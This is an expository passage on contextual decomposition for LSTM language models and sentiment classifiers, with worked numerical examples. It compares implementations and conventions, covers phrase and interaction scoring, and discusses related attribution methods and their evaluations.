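CD also splits the new content, which is the product of the input gate and the candidate. Each has three shares, so their product expands into nine terms. Multiplying the forget gate's three shares by the old cell's two gives six more. Jumelet and colleagues count these 15 terms and note that five are inside. In the table, the gate is the input gate in the three candidate columns and the forget gate in the two old-cell columns.

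| Gate share | Candidate, inside | Candidate, intercept | Candidate, outside | Old cell, inside | Old cell, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | inside | inside | outside | inside | outside |
| Intercept | inside | outside | outside | inside | outside |
| Outside | outside | outside | outside | outside | outside |

Any term with an outside factor is outside. A product of the phrase with an intercept is inside, since no other word takes part in it. With superscripts for the three shares of each gate and of the candidate, the inside part of the cell becomes

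$$\beta^c_t = (f^{\beta} + f^{b}) \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + i^{\beta} \odot (g^{\beta} + g^{b}) + i^{b} \odot g^{\beta}$$

and $\gamma^c_t$ is the sum of the other ten terms.

Continuing the example with invented shares, suppose the input gate is 0.9, with 0.3 from the phrase, 0.1 from outside and 0.5 from the intercept. The candidate is 0.5, with shares of 0.6, -0.2 and 0.1 in the same order. The network writes $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. The three inside terms are $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$, $0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.03$ and $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$, so the phrase gets 0.51 and the outside part gets the remaining -0.06. Adding the old content gives $0.737 + 0.51 = 1.247$ inside and $-0.237 - 0.06 = -0.297$ outside, which sum to the cell value of 0.95.

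Neither the phrase nor any other word contributes to the product of the two intercepts. It equals $\sigma(b_i)\tanh(b_g)$ when the intercepts come first, and the network adds this amount at every step, whatever the text. The formula in Murdoch and colleagues' paper always counts it as outside the phrase. INK Lab's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), which contains an adapted copy of Murdoch's code, counts it as inside whenever the current word belongs to the phrase. Each word in the phrase then adds a fixed amount to the phrase's share, so longer phrases receive more of it, which can affect comparisons between phrases of different lengths.

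### From the cell to the logits

The hidden state requires one more division. CD splits $\tanh(c_t)$ between the two parts of the cell with the two-input formula and multiplies both results by the output gate:

$$\beta_t = o_t \odot L(\beta^c_t), \qquad \gamma_t = o_t \odot L(\gamma^c_t)$$

In the example, $\tanh(0.95) = 0.740$ splits into 0.938 and -0.198. Multiplying both by the output gate's value of 0.5 gives 0.469 and -0.099, which add up to the unit's hidden value of 0.370.

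The output layer is linear, so it needs no further rule:

$$z_t = D\beta_t + D\gamma_t + b_d$$

The first term is the phrase's contribution to every logit. Murdoch and colleagues read it like a coefficient in a logistic regression. The phrase's contribution to the choice between "greet" and "greets" is therefore

$$(D_{\text{greet}} - D_{\text{greets}}) \cdot \beta_t$$

If this unit's two output weights differ by 2, the phrase contributes 0.938 in favour of "greet" and the rest contributes -0.198. The total of 0.740 multiplies the probability of "greet" relative to "greets" by about 2.1. In the English model, a phrase's contribution is the sum of such terms over all 650 units of the top layer. The difference between the two words' output intercepts is a separate third part.

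Murdoch and colleagues give equations for a single layer. To apply the method to the two-layer language model, Jumelet and colleagues pass both parts up to the second layer as well as forward in time. The first layer's $\beta$ joins the second layer's inside input and its $\gamma$ joins the outside input, in place of the word's embedding. They also initialise the outside part with the states the LSTM reaches after reading a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker, which worked better than starting from zeros.

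### Choices that change the shares

Jumelet and colleagues object to putting the intercept first, because its share then does not depend on the size of the other inputs. In the forget-gate example, the phrase and the intercept both contribute 1. With the intercept first, its share is 0.231, the amount it raises the gate above $\sigma(0)$, while the phrase's share is 0.190. Averaged over all six orders, the phrase and the intercept each have a share of 0.204, and the outside input has a share of -0.408. Jumelet and colleagues noticed how much this choice matters only after reviewers had read their paper. They then switched to using all orders, which changed their exact figures but not their conclusions.

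The choice of where to assign the sigmoid's constant term is less visible but has a larger effect. For tanh, the shares add up to the whole output, because $\tanh(0) = 0$. For the sigmoid, they add up to $\sigma(\text{total}) - \sigma(0)$, which leaves a constant of 0.5 to assign. Murdoch and colleagues say only that the sigmoid rule is analogous to the tanh rule. The code in INK Lab's repository assigns all of $\sigma(b)$, including the 0.5, to the intercept. Since products of the phrase with an intercept count toward the phrase's share, this constant contributes to that share at every step, even when $b = 0$.

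diagnnose, the library that Jumelet and Hupkes built for this kind of analysis, makes the destination of the constant an explicit setting. Its contextual decomposer adds the constant to the outside part. The table shows what the options do to the forget-gate step, where the cell retains 0.5 in every case.

| How to divide the forget gate | New inside part | New outside part |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept first, constant to the intercept | 0.737 | -0.237 |
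| All orders, constant to the intercept | 0.726 | -0.226 |
| All orders, constant to the outside part | 0.326 | 0.174 |
| No division, gate taken as given | 0.400 | 0.100 |

Changing the order of the intercept changes the result by about 0.01, while changing where the constant goes changes it by 0.4. In the last row, the gate is a fixed multiplier that affects all content equally, as in cell decomposition.

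Another difference is that the paper's equations treat the current word and the earlier inside part as separate inputs to each gate, while the code adds them together first. If each supplied half of the phrase's input of 1 in the example, keeping them separate would change the outside share from -0.421 to -0.428. Two correct implementations can therefore give results that differ by this small amount.

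Murdoch and colleagues divided the forget gate but left the output gate whole, because they found that dividing it brought no improvement. This raises a question of consistency, since a phrase keeps all the benefit if later words open the output gate but loses most of it if they hold the forget gate open. In the network that Lakretz and colleagues studied, the output gates of the number units open at the last word before the verb, so leaving the output gate whole lets all of the subject's inside content through. Jumelet and colleagues do divide the output gate, and in their version of the original rule, the part of the opening due to other words no longer counts towards the subject.

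### One pass per phrase

CD needs no training and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) report in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* that computing one CD score takes about as much computation as an ordinary run of the network. A single CD run scores the phrase's contribution to the prediction of every word in the vocabulary, because the last step only multiplies $\beta_t$ by the output weights.

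Each phrase needs its own run because the decomposition depends on which words are inside the phrase. For "the boys near the car", scoring each word takes five runs, and scoring every unbroken sequence of words takes 15. A sentence of 20 words has 210 such sequences. This is practical for a few thousand test sentences, but longer texts soon require a lot of computation.

Tracking all the words at once would avoid the repeated runs, but it would require evaluating each activation function for every subset of the words. Ten words have 1,024 subsets, and 20 have about a million. According to the diagnnose documentation, the exact calculation is infeasible beyond about ten words. The library can also sample orderings of the words at random, which introduces some error. CD keeps the number of combinations small at any sentence length by merging everything outside the phrase into one part.

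### Exact totals and conventional shares

At every step, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to the network's actual state, apart from rounding. Unlike the linear approximation around a fixed point, CD does not replace the LSTM with a simpler model, so approximation errors cannot build up over a long sentence. Implementations use the sum as a test. According to a comment in the INK Lab code, the two scores should add up to the model's output without the output intercept, and diagnnose can check the sum after each operation and warn if it is wrong.

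However, a correct total is weak evidence that the shares are correct. All four rows of the table above pass the test, even though the inside part ranges from 0.326 to 0.737. A misprint in *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing* (Murdoch, 2019) is a clearer example. Its two-input formula subtracts $\tanh(y_1)$ where the original subtracts $\tanh(y_2)$, so each input gets exactly half of the output, regardless of the input's size. For $\tanh(1 + 2)$, both shares are just under 0.498, and they still add up to 0.995.

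The remaining choices are conventions: how to divide an activation function, which products count as inside, and how to handle intercepts and constants. The LSTM's equations do not determine these choices, but researchers can defend a convention by its properties, such as treating equal inputs equally, or by how well its scores perform in tests. Two of the three researchers behind CD changed their convention within a year. When Singh and colleagues extended the method to deep image networks, averaging over orders produced unrealistically large scores in irrelevant parts of the image. They switched to a rule that always puts the phrase first and assigns the remainder to the outside part. In the tanh example, this would give the phrase 0.762 instead of 0.396. They also divided each intercept between the two parts in proportion to the size of their inputs. On their small sentiment LSTM, the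 changes made little difference.

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, make a more basic objection. The inside part is supposed to come from the phrase alone, but the formula for it contains the outside input. A phrase that contributes 1 to a tanh gets 0.396 if the rest of the sentence contributes 2, and 0.762 if the rest contributes -1. The phrase-first rule avoids this in the activation function, but Singh and colleagues' way of dividing the intercepts brings the dependence back. Jin and colleagues instead sample many possible surroundings for the phrase from a language model and average its effect over them:

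$$\beta' = \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[\sigma(\beta + \gamma) - \sigma(\gamma)\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ stands for any activation function. The average no longer depends on the particular words that the sampling replaces, but it is also less specific to the sentence at hand. It makes sense to let the rest of a sentence affect the answer when finding out what "boys" contributed to "greet" in that sentence. But measuring what "not" and "good" add by being combined requires a value for each word that excludes the other's influence, which the original rule does not guarantee.

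## Scoring phrases, negation and interactions between words

In a film review, "not" and "bad" usually both count against the film, but "not bad" counts in its favour. Separate scores for the two words cannot show this, because the change comes from their combination. Contextual decomposition can score the phrase as a whole, so Murdoch and colleagues measure the effect of the combination by subtraction:

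$$I = \phi(\text{not bad}) - \phi(\text{not}) - \phi(\text{bad})$$

The CD score $\phi$ of a word or phrase is its inside part $\beta$ multiplied by the output weights. If "not" scores -0.5, "bad" scores -2 and "not bad" scores 1, the interaction is $1 - (-0.5 - 2) = 3.5$.

Much of this interaction comes from the gates. When the network processes "bad", the earlier "not" affects the input gate through the hidden state, while "bad" contributes directly to the candidate. The product of these two contributions is part of the phrase's score but not of either word's score, so subtracting the word scores from the phrase's score isolates it.

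### Sentiment tests

Murdoch and colleagues tested CD on LSTMs that classify reviews as positive or negative, not on language models. One dataset, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), contains film reviews with human sentiment labels for each phrase and for the whole review. The LSTM's accuracy on it was 87.2%, compared with 83.2% for a logistic regression that ignores word order. On the other dataset, Yelp reviews, the LSTM's error rate was 4.6%, compared with 5.7% for a logistic regression on short word sequences.

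The researchers first tested how well each method scored single words. They compared the scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression, which gives each word one fixed, easily read coefficient. CD's scores had the highest correlation with these coefficients on SST, but cell decomposition did better on Yelp. For computational reasons, the Yelp results cover only texts of up to 40 words, although the average review has about 160.

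The next tests used phrases whose parts have opposite sentiments. The phrase "used to be my favorite" is negative, but "favorite" is strongly positive, with a coefficient in the 93rd percentile. The older methods scored "favorite" as neutral or very negative. CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The researchers then searched the Yelp data for other short phrases containing a part with the opposite sentiment. The older methods gave positive and negative parts nearly identical score distributions, whereas CD clearly separated them.

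They repeated this on a larger scale with SST reviews that contain a phrase one third to two thirds as long as the review and with the opposite label. They measured the separation between the positive and negative phrases' scores with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The statistic is 1 if every positive phrase scores above every negative one.

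| Method | Word correlation, SST | Word correlation, Yelp | Separation of opposed phrases, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Leave one out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |

Leave one out replaces a word's embedding with zeros and measures the change in the output. Gradient times input estimates the same kind of change from the slope of the output at the actual text, and integrated gradients averages the slope along a path from a neutral text to the actual one. Cell decomposition has a separation of 0 because it tended to score the negative phrases higher than the positive ones. Integrated gradients gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score. All of these methods except leave one out score a phrase by summing its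 words' scores, so any influence of the rest of the review on those words carries over to the phrase.

To study negation, Murdoch and colleagues collected SST phrases of fewer than ten words that begin with a negation such as "not", "lacks" or "never" and continue with a positive or negative phrase. Examples are "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting". They computed each phrase's interaction by subtracting the scores of the negation and the negated phrase from the score of the whole. The interactions that made a phrase positive were clearly separate from those that made it negative, and both groups lay at the edges of the distribution of all interactions in short phrases. Leave one out, the only other method in the comparison that can score interactions, detected some of them, but its scores for the two groups overlapped around zero.

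CD also gives each phrase a vector, since $\beta$ at the end of the text has one entry per hidden unit. The researchers averaged these vectors over the occurrences of each word and interaction and looked for the most similar ones. The nearest neighbours of the interaction in "not bad" included those in "never dull" and "never fails", and the neighbours of "not entertaining" included "not funny" and "not engaging". The LSTM therefore seems to combine negation with different adjectives in a similar way, but the evidence is only a few selected examples.

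### Comparing an LSTM with a model that ignores word order

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, consider the comparison with logistic regression inadequate because the linear model ignores word order and context, which the LSTM can use. A method that gave "favorite" the same positive score in every review could match the linear coefficients perfectly without showing anything about how the LSTM handles "used to be my favorite". Arras and colleagues extend the objection to phrases, because the human phrase labels and the scores from short word sequences also ignore the rest of the sentence.

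The objection is strongest when the word test is used to rank methods. In Murdoch and colleagues' results on SST, gradient times input comes last on words but second on opposed phrases, while integrated gradients comes second on words and fourth on phrases. A high correlation with the linear model is therefore a poor guide to how well a method handles phrases. The correlation is still somewhat useful as a minimum requirement, since an LSTM that classifies most reviews correctly should usually treat "awful" as negative. The phrase tests are more informative, but they measure agreement with human labels, and the network may get some of the phrases wrong.

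Arras and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using the network's own predictions to select examples. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a prediction's score back through the network and divides it among the words. In 213 two-word phrases like "not good" that their classifier judged negative, the negation had an average relevance of 2.5 for that judgement and the positive word had -1.4. In 347 phrases like "very good" that it judged very positive, both words had positive relevance, 1.1 for "very" and 4.5 for "good". These patterns are sensible, but LRP gives each word a single number, so it cannot separate what "not" contributes by itself from what it contributes by reversing "good", as an interaction score is meant to do. The same study also tested CD on arithmetic with known answers and by deleting words, which do not depend on a linear model or human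 labels.

### Merging words into a tree

A user who wants to find the important interactions in a review cannot inspect every possible phrase. Singh and colleagues therefore developed agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which builds a tree of phrases from the bottom up. For text, it works as follows:

1. Compute the CD score of every word and put the words in a queue, with the highest scores first.
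2. Take the highest-scoring item, along with any others close to it in score, and add them to the tree.
3. Extend each of these phrases by one neighbouring word, on the left or the right, to create new candidates.
4. Give each candidate a priority equal to its own CD score minus the score of the phrase it extends, and put it in the queue.
5. Repeat until the tree covers the whole text.

In the toy example "not very good", the method first joins "very" and "good" into a strongly positive phrase and then adds "not", which makes the whole phrase negative. The tree shows each phrase's score at the point where the phrase forms.

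Singh and colleagues call the priority in step 4 an interaction score, but unlike the interaction score for negation, it does not subtract the new word's own score. Suppose "great" and "fun" each score 2 and together score 4. They do not interact, yet extending "great" by "fun" has a priority of 2. The tree can therefore group adjacent words that have strong scores but do not interact, and a reader has to check whether a phrase's score differs from the sum of its parts' scores.

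The trees can help locate a mistake. Singh and colleagues' LSTM wrongly classified one review as positive, although its tree correctly showed a positive score for "a great ensemble cast" and a negative score for "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary". The error appeared only where the two phrases joined, which scores for single words would not have shown. This suggests that the network processed each phrase correctly but combined them wrongly.

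*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) contrasts ACD with HEDGE, which builds the tree in the opposite direction by starting with the whole text and splitting it into smaller phrases.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether people benefit from the trees. Eleven graduate students who had taken a machine learning class saw explanations of predictions from two models and had to pick the more accurate model. For SST, the weaker model was a copy of the LSTM with a quarter of its weights shuffled, which lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. Each question showed two reviews, one that only the better model had classified correctly and one that only the weaker model had, so the students could not just choose the model with the right answer.

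On SST, students did better than chance with the trees and with plain CD scores, but not with integrated gradients or occlusion (leaving out a word or phrase). The difference between the trees and plain CD was not significant. Each method received 33 answers, all about the same three sets of examples, which is too few to detect a small benefit of the trees.

In a second task, the students ranked the explanations by how much each made them trust the model. On SST, the trees ranked significantly higher than all other methods (p < 0.005). However, the students saw only correct predictions, and a convincing explanation might also raise trust in wrong ones. The ranking also does not measure whether an explanation matches the network's computation.

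### Removing the influence of the surrounding words

An interaction score requires a value for each word on its own, and CD does not quite provide one. Suppose two words are the only inputs to a tanh and contribute 1 each. Together they produce $\tanh(2) = 0.964$, while either word alone would produce 0.762, so the joint output is 0.56 less than the sum of their separate effects. But CD gives each word 0.482, half of the joint output, because it averages the word's effect with and without the other word. The two scores add up to 0.964, so the interaction score is 0. If the rest of the sentence contributes another 2, the same two words have an interaction score of -0.27.

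Jin and colleagues therefore set two requirements for phrase scores. A phrase's score should not simply be the sum of its words' scores, and it should stay the same when the text around the phrase changes. CD meets only the first. To meet the second, they train a language model on the classifier's training texts and use it to replace the ten words nearest to the phrase in 20 different ways.

The simpler of their two methods is sampling and occlusion (SOC). For each sampled version of the text, it compares the classifier's score with the phrase in place and with padding symbols instead:

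$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[s(p, \hat{x}_k) - s(\text{padding}, \hat{x}_k)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the classifier's score, $\hat{x}_k$ is the $k$-th sampled context, and $K$ is 20. SOC works with any classifier because it uses only the output. Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) works inside the network, where it averages the phrase's effect on each activation function over the sampled texts. In an LSTM, it does the same for the products of gates and content.

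Jin and colleagues compared these methods on a 128-unit LSTM with 82% accuracy on SST-2, the two-class version of SST. The table shows how well word scores correlate with a linear model's coefficients and how well phrase scores correlate with human labels. Direct feed, the simplest alternative, gives the network only the phrase and uses its output as the score.

| Method | Words | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
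| CD | 0.623 | 0.473 |
| CD with the modified rules from ACD | 0.250 | 0.186 |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 0.490 |
| Direct feed | 0.680 | 0.559 |
| SOC | 0.723 | 0.565 |
| SCD | 0.715 | 0.566 |

CD did slightly worse than occlusion here, although it clearly outperformed the similar leave-one-out method in Murdoch and colleagues' tests. The modified rules, which Singh and colleagues introduced for deep image networks, did much worse than both. A decomposition rule's success on one network is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another, even when the architecture and task are the same.

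SCD and SOC also beat direct feed on phrases by less than 0.01. The main evidence for these more complicated methods comes from a separate experiment. Direct feed assumes that the network gives sensible outputs for fragments, which differ a great deal from the full sentences it was trained on. Jin and colleagues trained another LSTM on the original data plus isolated words with reversed labels. It classified reviews as accurately as before, but the correlations for direct feed fell to -0.38 for words and 0.09 for phrases. Those for SCD and SOC stayed above 0.60 for words and 0.55 for phrases. Such a network is artificial, but it shows that a network's response to an isolated fragment can differ completely from how it uses that fragment in a sentence.

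The objection of Arras and colleagues applies especially strongly to these results. Human labels describe the sentiment of a phrase without the rest of the review, so they favor a score that averages out the rest of the review. The improvement from 0.473 to 0.566 shows that SCD is closer to what a phrase means on its own, but not that it is closer to what the network computed for a particular review.

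### Is context independence desirable for a single prediction?

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that context independence turns the task into a "global explanation problem", which concerns a model's average behaviour. They argue that such averages still explain individual predictions well when arranged in a tree. In support of this, people ranked explanations of an LSTM that identifies relations between people and organisations, and they trusted SCD more than CD or direct feed (p < 10⁻⁶). As in the earlier study, the ranking measures trust, not accuracy.

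Averaging a word's scores can hide the reason for an error. Arras and colleagues' classifier misjudged the sentence "it never fails to engage us" as negative. Relevance scores indicated that it had ignored "never" here, although it had taken the word into account in "never engages us". The researchers suspect that the strong negative effect of "fails" outweighed it. A score for "never" averaged over many contexts would probably show that the network handles negation, which is true in general but does not explain this mistake.

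For number agreement, the averaging could remove the effect a researcher wants to explain. In "the boys near the car greet", SCD or SOC would replace the words around "boys" with samples from a language model. "Boys" would be the subject in some samples and an intervening noun in others, as in "the mother of the boys". The average would then mix contributions that favor the correct verb form with contributions that favor the wrong one. Jin and colleagues found that performance stopped improving once the replaced context was fairly large, and inferred that words seldom interact with distant ones. That may hold for sentiment, but verbs regularly agree with distant subjects.

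Averaging is still useful for measuring interactions, but it does not need to cover the whole context. A researcher interested only in the pair "not good" could score one word by averaging over replacements for the other and keep the rest of the sentence fixed, which would preserve more of the actual context.

### Interdependence in a language model

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, adapted the interaction score to language models. A sentiment score refers to one class, but a language model has thousands of possible next words. They therefore measure the interaction in the whole hidden state and ignore which words it favours. For two separate sets of words $A$ and $B$, they define decompositional interdependence (DI) as

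$$DI(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h_{A \cup B} - (h_A + h_B)\rVert}{\lVert h_{A \cup B}\rVert}$$

where $h_A$ is the inside part of the hidden state when $A$ is in focus, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a vector. They take the state right after the later of the two words. If a network with two units has $h_A = (0.6, 0.2)$, $h_B = (0.1, 0.3)$ and $h_{A \cup B} = (0.9, 0.1)$, the difference is $(0.2, -0.4)$ and DI is about 0.49. A DI of 0 means that the contributions simply add up. Unlike the score for "not bad", DI has no sign, so it cannot distinguish words that strengthen each other from words that cancel out.

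Saphra and Lopez illustrate the idea with "slice of cake", whose meaning comes from its separate words, and the idiom "piece of cake", whose meaning does not. They expect higher interdependence in the idiom but leave testing this to future work. In their main experiment, they test whether words that are close in a sentence's structure also interact more. They measure syntactic distance as the number of links between two words in a dependency tree, which connects each word to the word it modifies or depends on. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one link from "questions", two from "asked" and four from "the".

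Saphra and Lopez trained a one-layer LSTM with 400 units on Wikipedia text and computed DI for pairs of words in English sentences with annotated trees. Words that are close in the tree also tend to be close in the sentence, and nearby words interact more regardless of syntax, so they compared only pairs with the same number of words between them. They also separated open word classes such as nouns from closed ones such as determiners, which are easier to predict. In these comparisons, DI broadly fell as syntactic distance grew, and the trend was clearer for words further apart in the sentence. In an earlier version of the study, *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (2020), they computed DI from the logits and found the same relation.

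The trend suggests that the LSTM combines words roughly along syntactic lines, although its training included no parse trees. However, the trend is based on averages over many word pairs, and pairs with a close syntactic link may also differ in other ways, such as how often they occur together. Saphra and Lopez also note, as Jin and colleagues did, that CD may divide credit wrongly between a phrase and its interactions with other words. Such errors would affect DI, which consists entirely of differences between these shares. In the tanh example, two words that do the same thing have an interaction of 0 or -0.27 depending on the rest of the sentence, so some of the variation in DI may be unrelated to the two words.

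### Learning that "either" predicts "or"

Saphra and Lopez also measured DI during training to study how a network learns a dependency across several words, such as the one between "either" and "or" in "Either Socrates is mortal or not". The network might first learn to represent the short phrase in between and then build the longer relation on top of it, or it might learn the relation directly, regardless of the words in between.

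They created a corpus of a million tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, and inserted 1,000 examples of a rule. In each example, an opening symbol, standing for "either", was followed by a fixed number of filler tokens and then a closing symbol, standing for "or". The fillers were random and therefore unfamiliar in one version of the corpus, and came from a list of 100 sequences in the other. Each sequence occurred ten times inside the rule and 1,000 times elsewhere, often enough for the network to memorise it.

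Networks trained with familiar fillers learned to predict the closing symbol faster than those trained with unfamiliar fillers, as long as the test used the same familiar fillers. When the test used random fillers, they failed to predict it at any point in training, as if they had memorised whole sequences without learning the rule. But when Saphra and Lopez used CD to isolate the opening symbol's contribution, that contribution favoured the closing symbol at the right position, even with random fillers. This happened earlier in training than in the networks trained with unfamiliar fillers.

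Saphra and Lopez attribute the failure to the interaction between the opening symbol and the filler. With eight filler tokens, the network trained on unfamiliar fillers predicted the closing symbol with high probability from the opening symbol's contribution alone. In the network trained on familiar fillers, the probability rose substantially with each filler token added to the focus, although the filler is poor evidence for the closing symbol, since only about 1% of its occurrences come right before one. The DI between the opening symbol and the filler was also much higher in the network trained on familiar fillers, and it increased during training. They conclude that LSTMs learn from the bottom up, using short sequences they have already learned as a scaffold for longer relations.

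The paper also discusses another possible explanation for the faster learning. During training, the error signal from the closing symbol passes back through the filler. Unfamiliar tokens there produce large errors that can drown out this signal, while familiar ones produce small errors. The higher DI supports the scaffold explanation more directly, because it indicates that the network combines the opening symbol with the filler. But the claim that the network learned the rule and could not apply it to new fillers depends on how CD divides credit. With new fillers, the network's actual output did not follow the rule. CD gets the probability "from the opening symbol alone" by applying a softmax to one part of the logits, a step the network never performs. Changing only the opening symbol and measuring the effect on the real output would test the claim without relying on CD.

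### Interaction measures and known grammars

A network may not follow the syntactic trees used to describe sentences, so Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested interaction measures on networks that must have learned certain dependencies. They trained LSTMs with 20 hidden units to distinguish correct strings of an artificial language from strings with a single error, until the networks were 100% accurate on training and test data. A network that makes no errors on new strings has almost certainly learned the grammar, so a faithful measure should find the grammar's dependencies.

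In Jumelet and Zuidema's simplest language, the first two symbols are identical and the rest are random, so only the interaction between those two matters. A harder language consists of properly nested round and square brackets, in which each opening bracket depends on its closing partner. For each symbol, they ranked its interactions with all the others and recorded where the correct partner ranked on a scale from 0 to 1. Random scores give an average rank of about 0.5.

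Most of the measures have to replace symbols in the string, and the choice of replacement turned out to be crucial. The table shows the average rank of the correct partner in the bracket language for three measures and three kinds of replacement.

| Measure | Vector of zeros | Same bracket, other type | Sampled to fit the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
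| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | – |

Group ablation measures the effect of removing two symbols together. The Shapley interaction index extends the Shapley value from single inputs to groups, and integrated Hessians measures how one input changes the contribution of another. The Shapley index was barely better than chance when zeros replaced the symbols, but it was perfect when round and square brackets replaced each other. Changing one bracket makes the string invalid and changing its partner as well makes it valid again, so this replacement reveals the dependency between them. Natural language has no such convenient substitute for a word. Sampling symbols that fit the remaining string worked nearly as well and is more general, but it requires a good model of the language.

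The ranking of replacements was different for natural language. Jumelet and Zuidema applied the measures to RoBERTa, a transformer, after training it to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They checked how highly each word's interaction with its parent in the dependency tree ranked. Zeros were among the best replacements, with a score of 0.746 for the Shapley index, while group ablation with sampled words scored 0.491, about chance. Either the results on artificial languages do not predict performance on real ones, or RoBERTa relies less on dependency structure than expected. We cannot tell which from this experiment, because we do not know independently which interactions RoBERTa uses. The link between DI and syntactic distance is uncertain for the same reason, since it also rests on comparing a network's interactions with trees that the network may not use.

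Jumelet and Zuidema did not test measures based on CD because, they said, these allow interactions only between contiguous groups of words. That is true of ACD, which extends phrases one neighbour at a time, but Saphra and Lopez computed DI for non-adjacent words. The CD equations only require each word to be marked as in focus or not. Scoring every pair of brackets would take one run per bracket and one per pair, far fewer than the exact Shapley index requires for long strings. CD also needs no replacement symbols, but its rule for activation functions compares each share with an input of zero, and zeros were the least successful replacement in the bracket language. The same LSTMs could be used to test whether CD shares this weakness.

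## Decomposing agreement and pronoun predictions in a language model

If the words "near the car" keep the plural number of "boys" in the network until it predicts "greet", the original rules of contextual decomposition attribute the prediction mostly to those words rather than to "boys". Generalised contextual decomposition (GCD), by Jumelet and colleagues, lets researchers choose which products of gates and content count towards a word's contribution, so the prediction can still be attributed to the subject. They used GCD to find out what makes the shared English LSTM assign a higher probability to "greet" than to "greets", or to "he" than to "she".

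### Counting what later words preserve

Hupkes (2020), in *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, explains the problem using the number units found by ablation. The gates of these units depend partly on the words after the subject. If a product counts as outside the subject whenever words outside the subject contribute to its gate, much of the number information in these units no longer counts towards the subject.

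Jumelet and colleagues therefore move a product from outside to inside when its content comes from the phrase in focus and its gate share comes from other words. A product stays outside if its content comes from another word and its gate share comes from the phrase. They took the idea from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for LSTMs that gives credit to the content and none to the gate.

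In the earlier forget-gate example, the gate's value of 0.5 consists of 0.190 from the phrase, 0.731 from the intercept and -0.421 from everything else. The old cell holds 0.8 from the phrase and 0.2 from outside. All three gate shares now multiply the phrase's content:

$$\text{inside: } (0.190 + 0.731 - 0.421) \times 0.8 = 0.400$$

$$\text{outside: } (0.190 + 0.731 - 0.421) \times 0.2 = 0.100$$

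The original rule gave 0.737 and -0.237. The new numbers are easier to interpret because the gate halves the cell and each part is halved with it. If later words hold the gate at 0.993 for three steps, the new rule counts 0.78 of the subject's 0.8 as inside, compared with 0.1 under the original rule. If later words close the gate, the inside part disappears along with the cell's content.

Since the three shares of a gate add up to the gate itself, the new rule simplifies to

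$$\beta^c_t = f_t \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g^{\beta} + i^{\beta} \odot g^{b}$$

plus the product of the two intercepts, $i^b \odot g^b$, at words that belong to the phrase. How one divides the forget gate therefore no longer affects the phrase's old content. The division of the input gate and the candidate still matters, and so does that of the output gate. The published equations extend the new rule only to the forget and input gates, although Hupkes's argument applies just as well to an output gate that opens before the verb.

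The change makes interactions harder to measure. The interaction score for "not bad" relies on the original rule, which excludes the effect of "not" on the input gate from the score for "bad" alone. The new rule includes that effect in the score for "bad". This suits agreement, where the aim is to measure how much of the subject's number reaches the verb, but it would obscure the effect of negation. Jumelet and colleagues say that attributing such products entirely to the phrase is not quite correct.

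### Three sets of interactions

Because the researcher chooses the inside products, the same method can address different questions. Jumelet and colleagues use three sets:

| Product | Original CD | IN | INTERCEPT* | ¬INTERCEPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside content, inside gate | inside | inside | inside | inside |
| Inside part with an intercept | inside | inside | inside | outside |
| Inside content, outside gate | outside | inside | inside | inside |
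| Outside content, inside gate | outside | outside | outside | outside |
| Intercept with intercept | outside | inside at words of the phrase | inside | outside |

IN measures the contribution of a phrase, such as the subject. ¬INTERCEPT does the same without any product that contains an intercept.

INTERCEPT* has no phrase in focus. It treats the network's initial states as inside and every word's embedding as outside, so its inside part comes only from the initial states and the intercepts. The words still influence the result, because their gate shares can preserve or erase that content. None of the sets includes the output intercept $b_d$, a separate constant for each word in the vocabulary.

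### Reading a decomposition matrix

GCD scores how much each input contributes to each later prediction, and Jumelet and colleagues arrange these scores in a decomposition matrix. Each row is an input word and each column is a predicted word, with extra rows for the initial states and the output intercept. For a sentence from the agreement task, the last two columns are the correct and incorrect verb forms. Each cell contains the input's contribution divided by the logit of the predicted word, $\beta^z / z$, so a value of 0.5 means that the input supplies half of the logit. If the logit is positive, a negative value means that the input lowers it.

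The values in a column do not have to add up to 1, because each row comes from a separate run and the divisions differ between runs.

Cells in the same column share a denominator, so a reader can compare them directly. Hupkes warns against comparing cells in the same row. In "the doctor near the dogs knows", the subject's share of the singular verb's logit is twice its share of the plural verb's logit. If the plural verb's logit were much larger, the subject could still contribute more to that logit in absolute terms.

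A row can be misleading. For example, suppose "greet" has a logit of 8 and "greets" a logit of 6, and "boys" contributes 4 to the first and 3.3 to the second. The shares are 50% and 55%, so "boys" appears to favour "greets". In fact, it adds 0.7 more to the logit of "greet", which makes "greet" about twice as probable relative to "greets".

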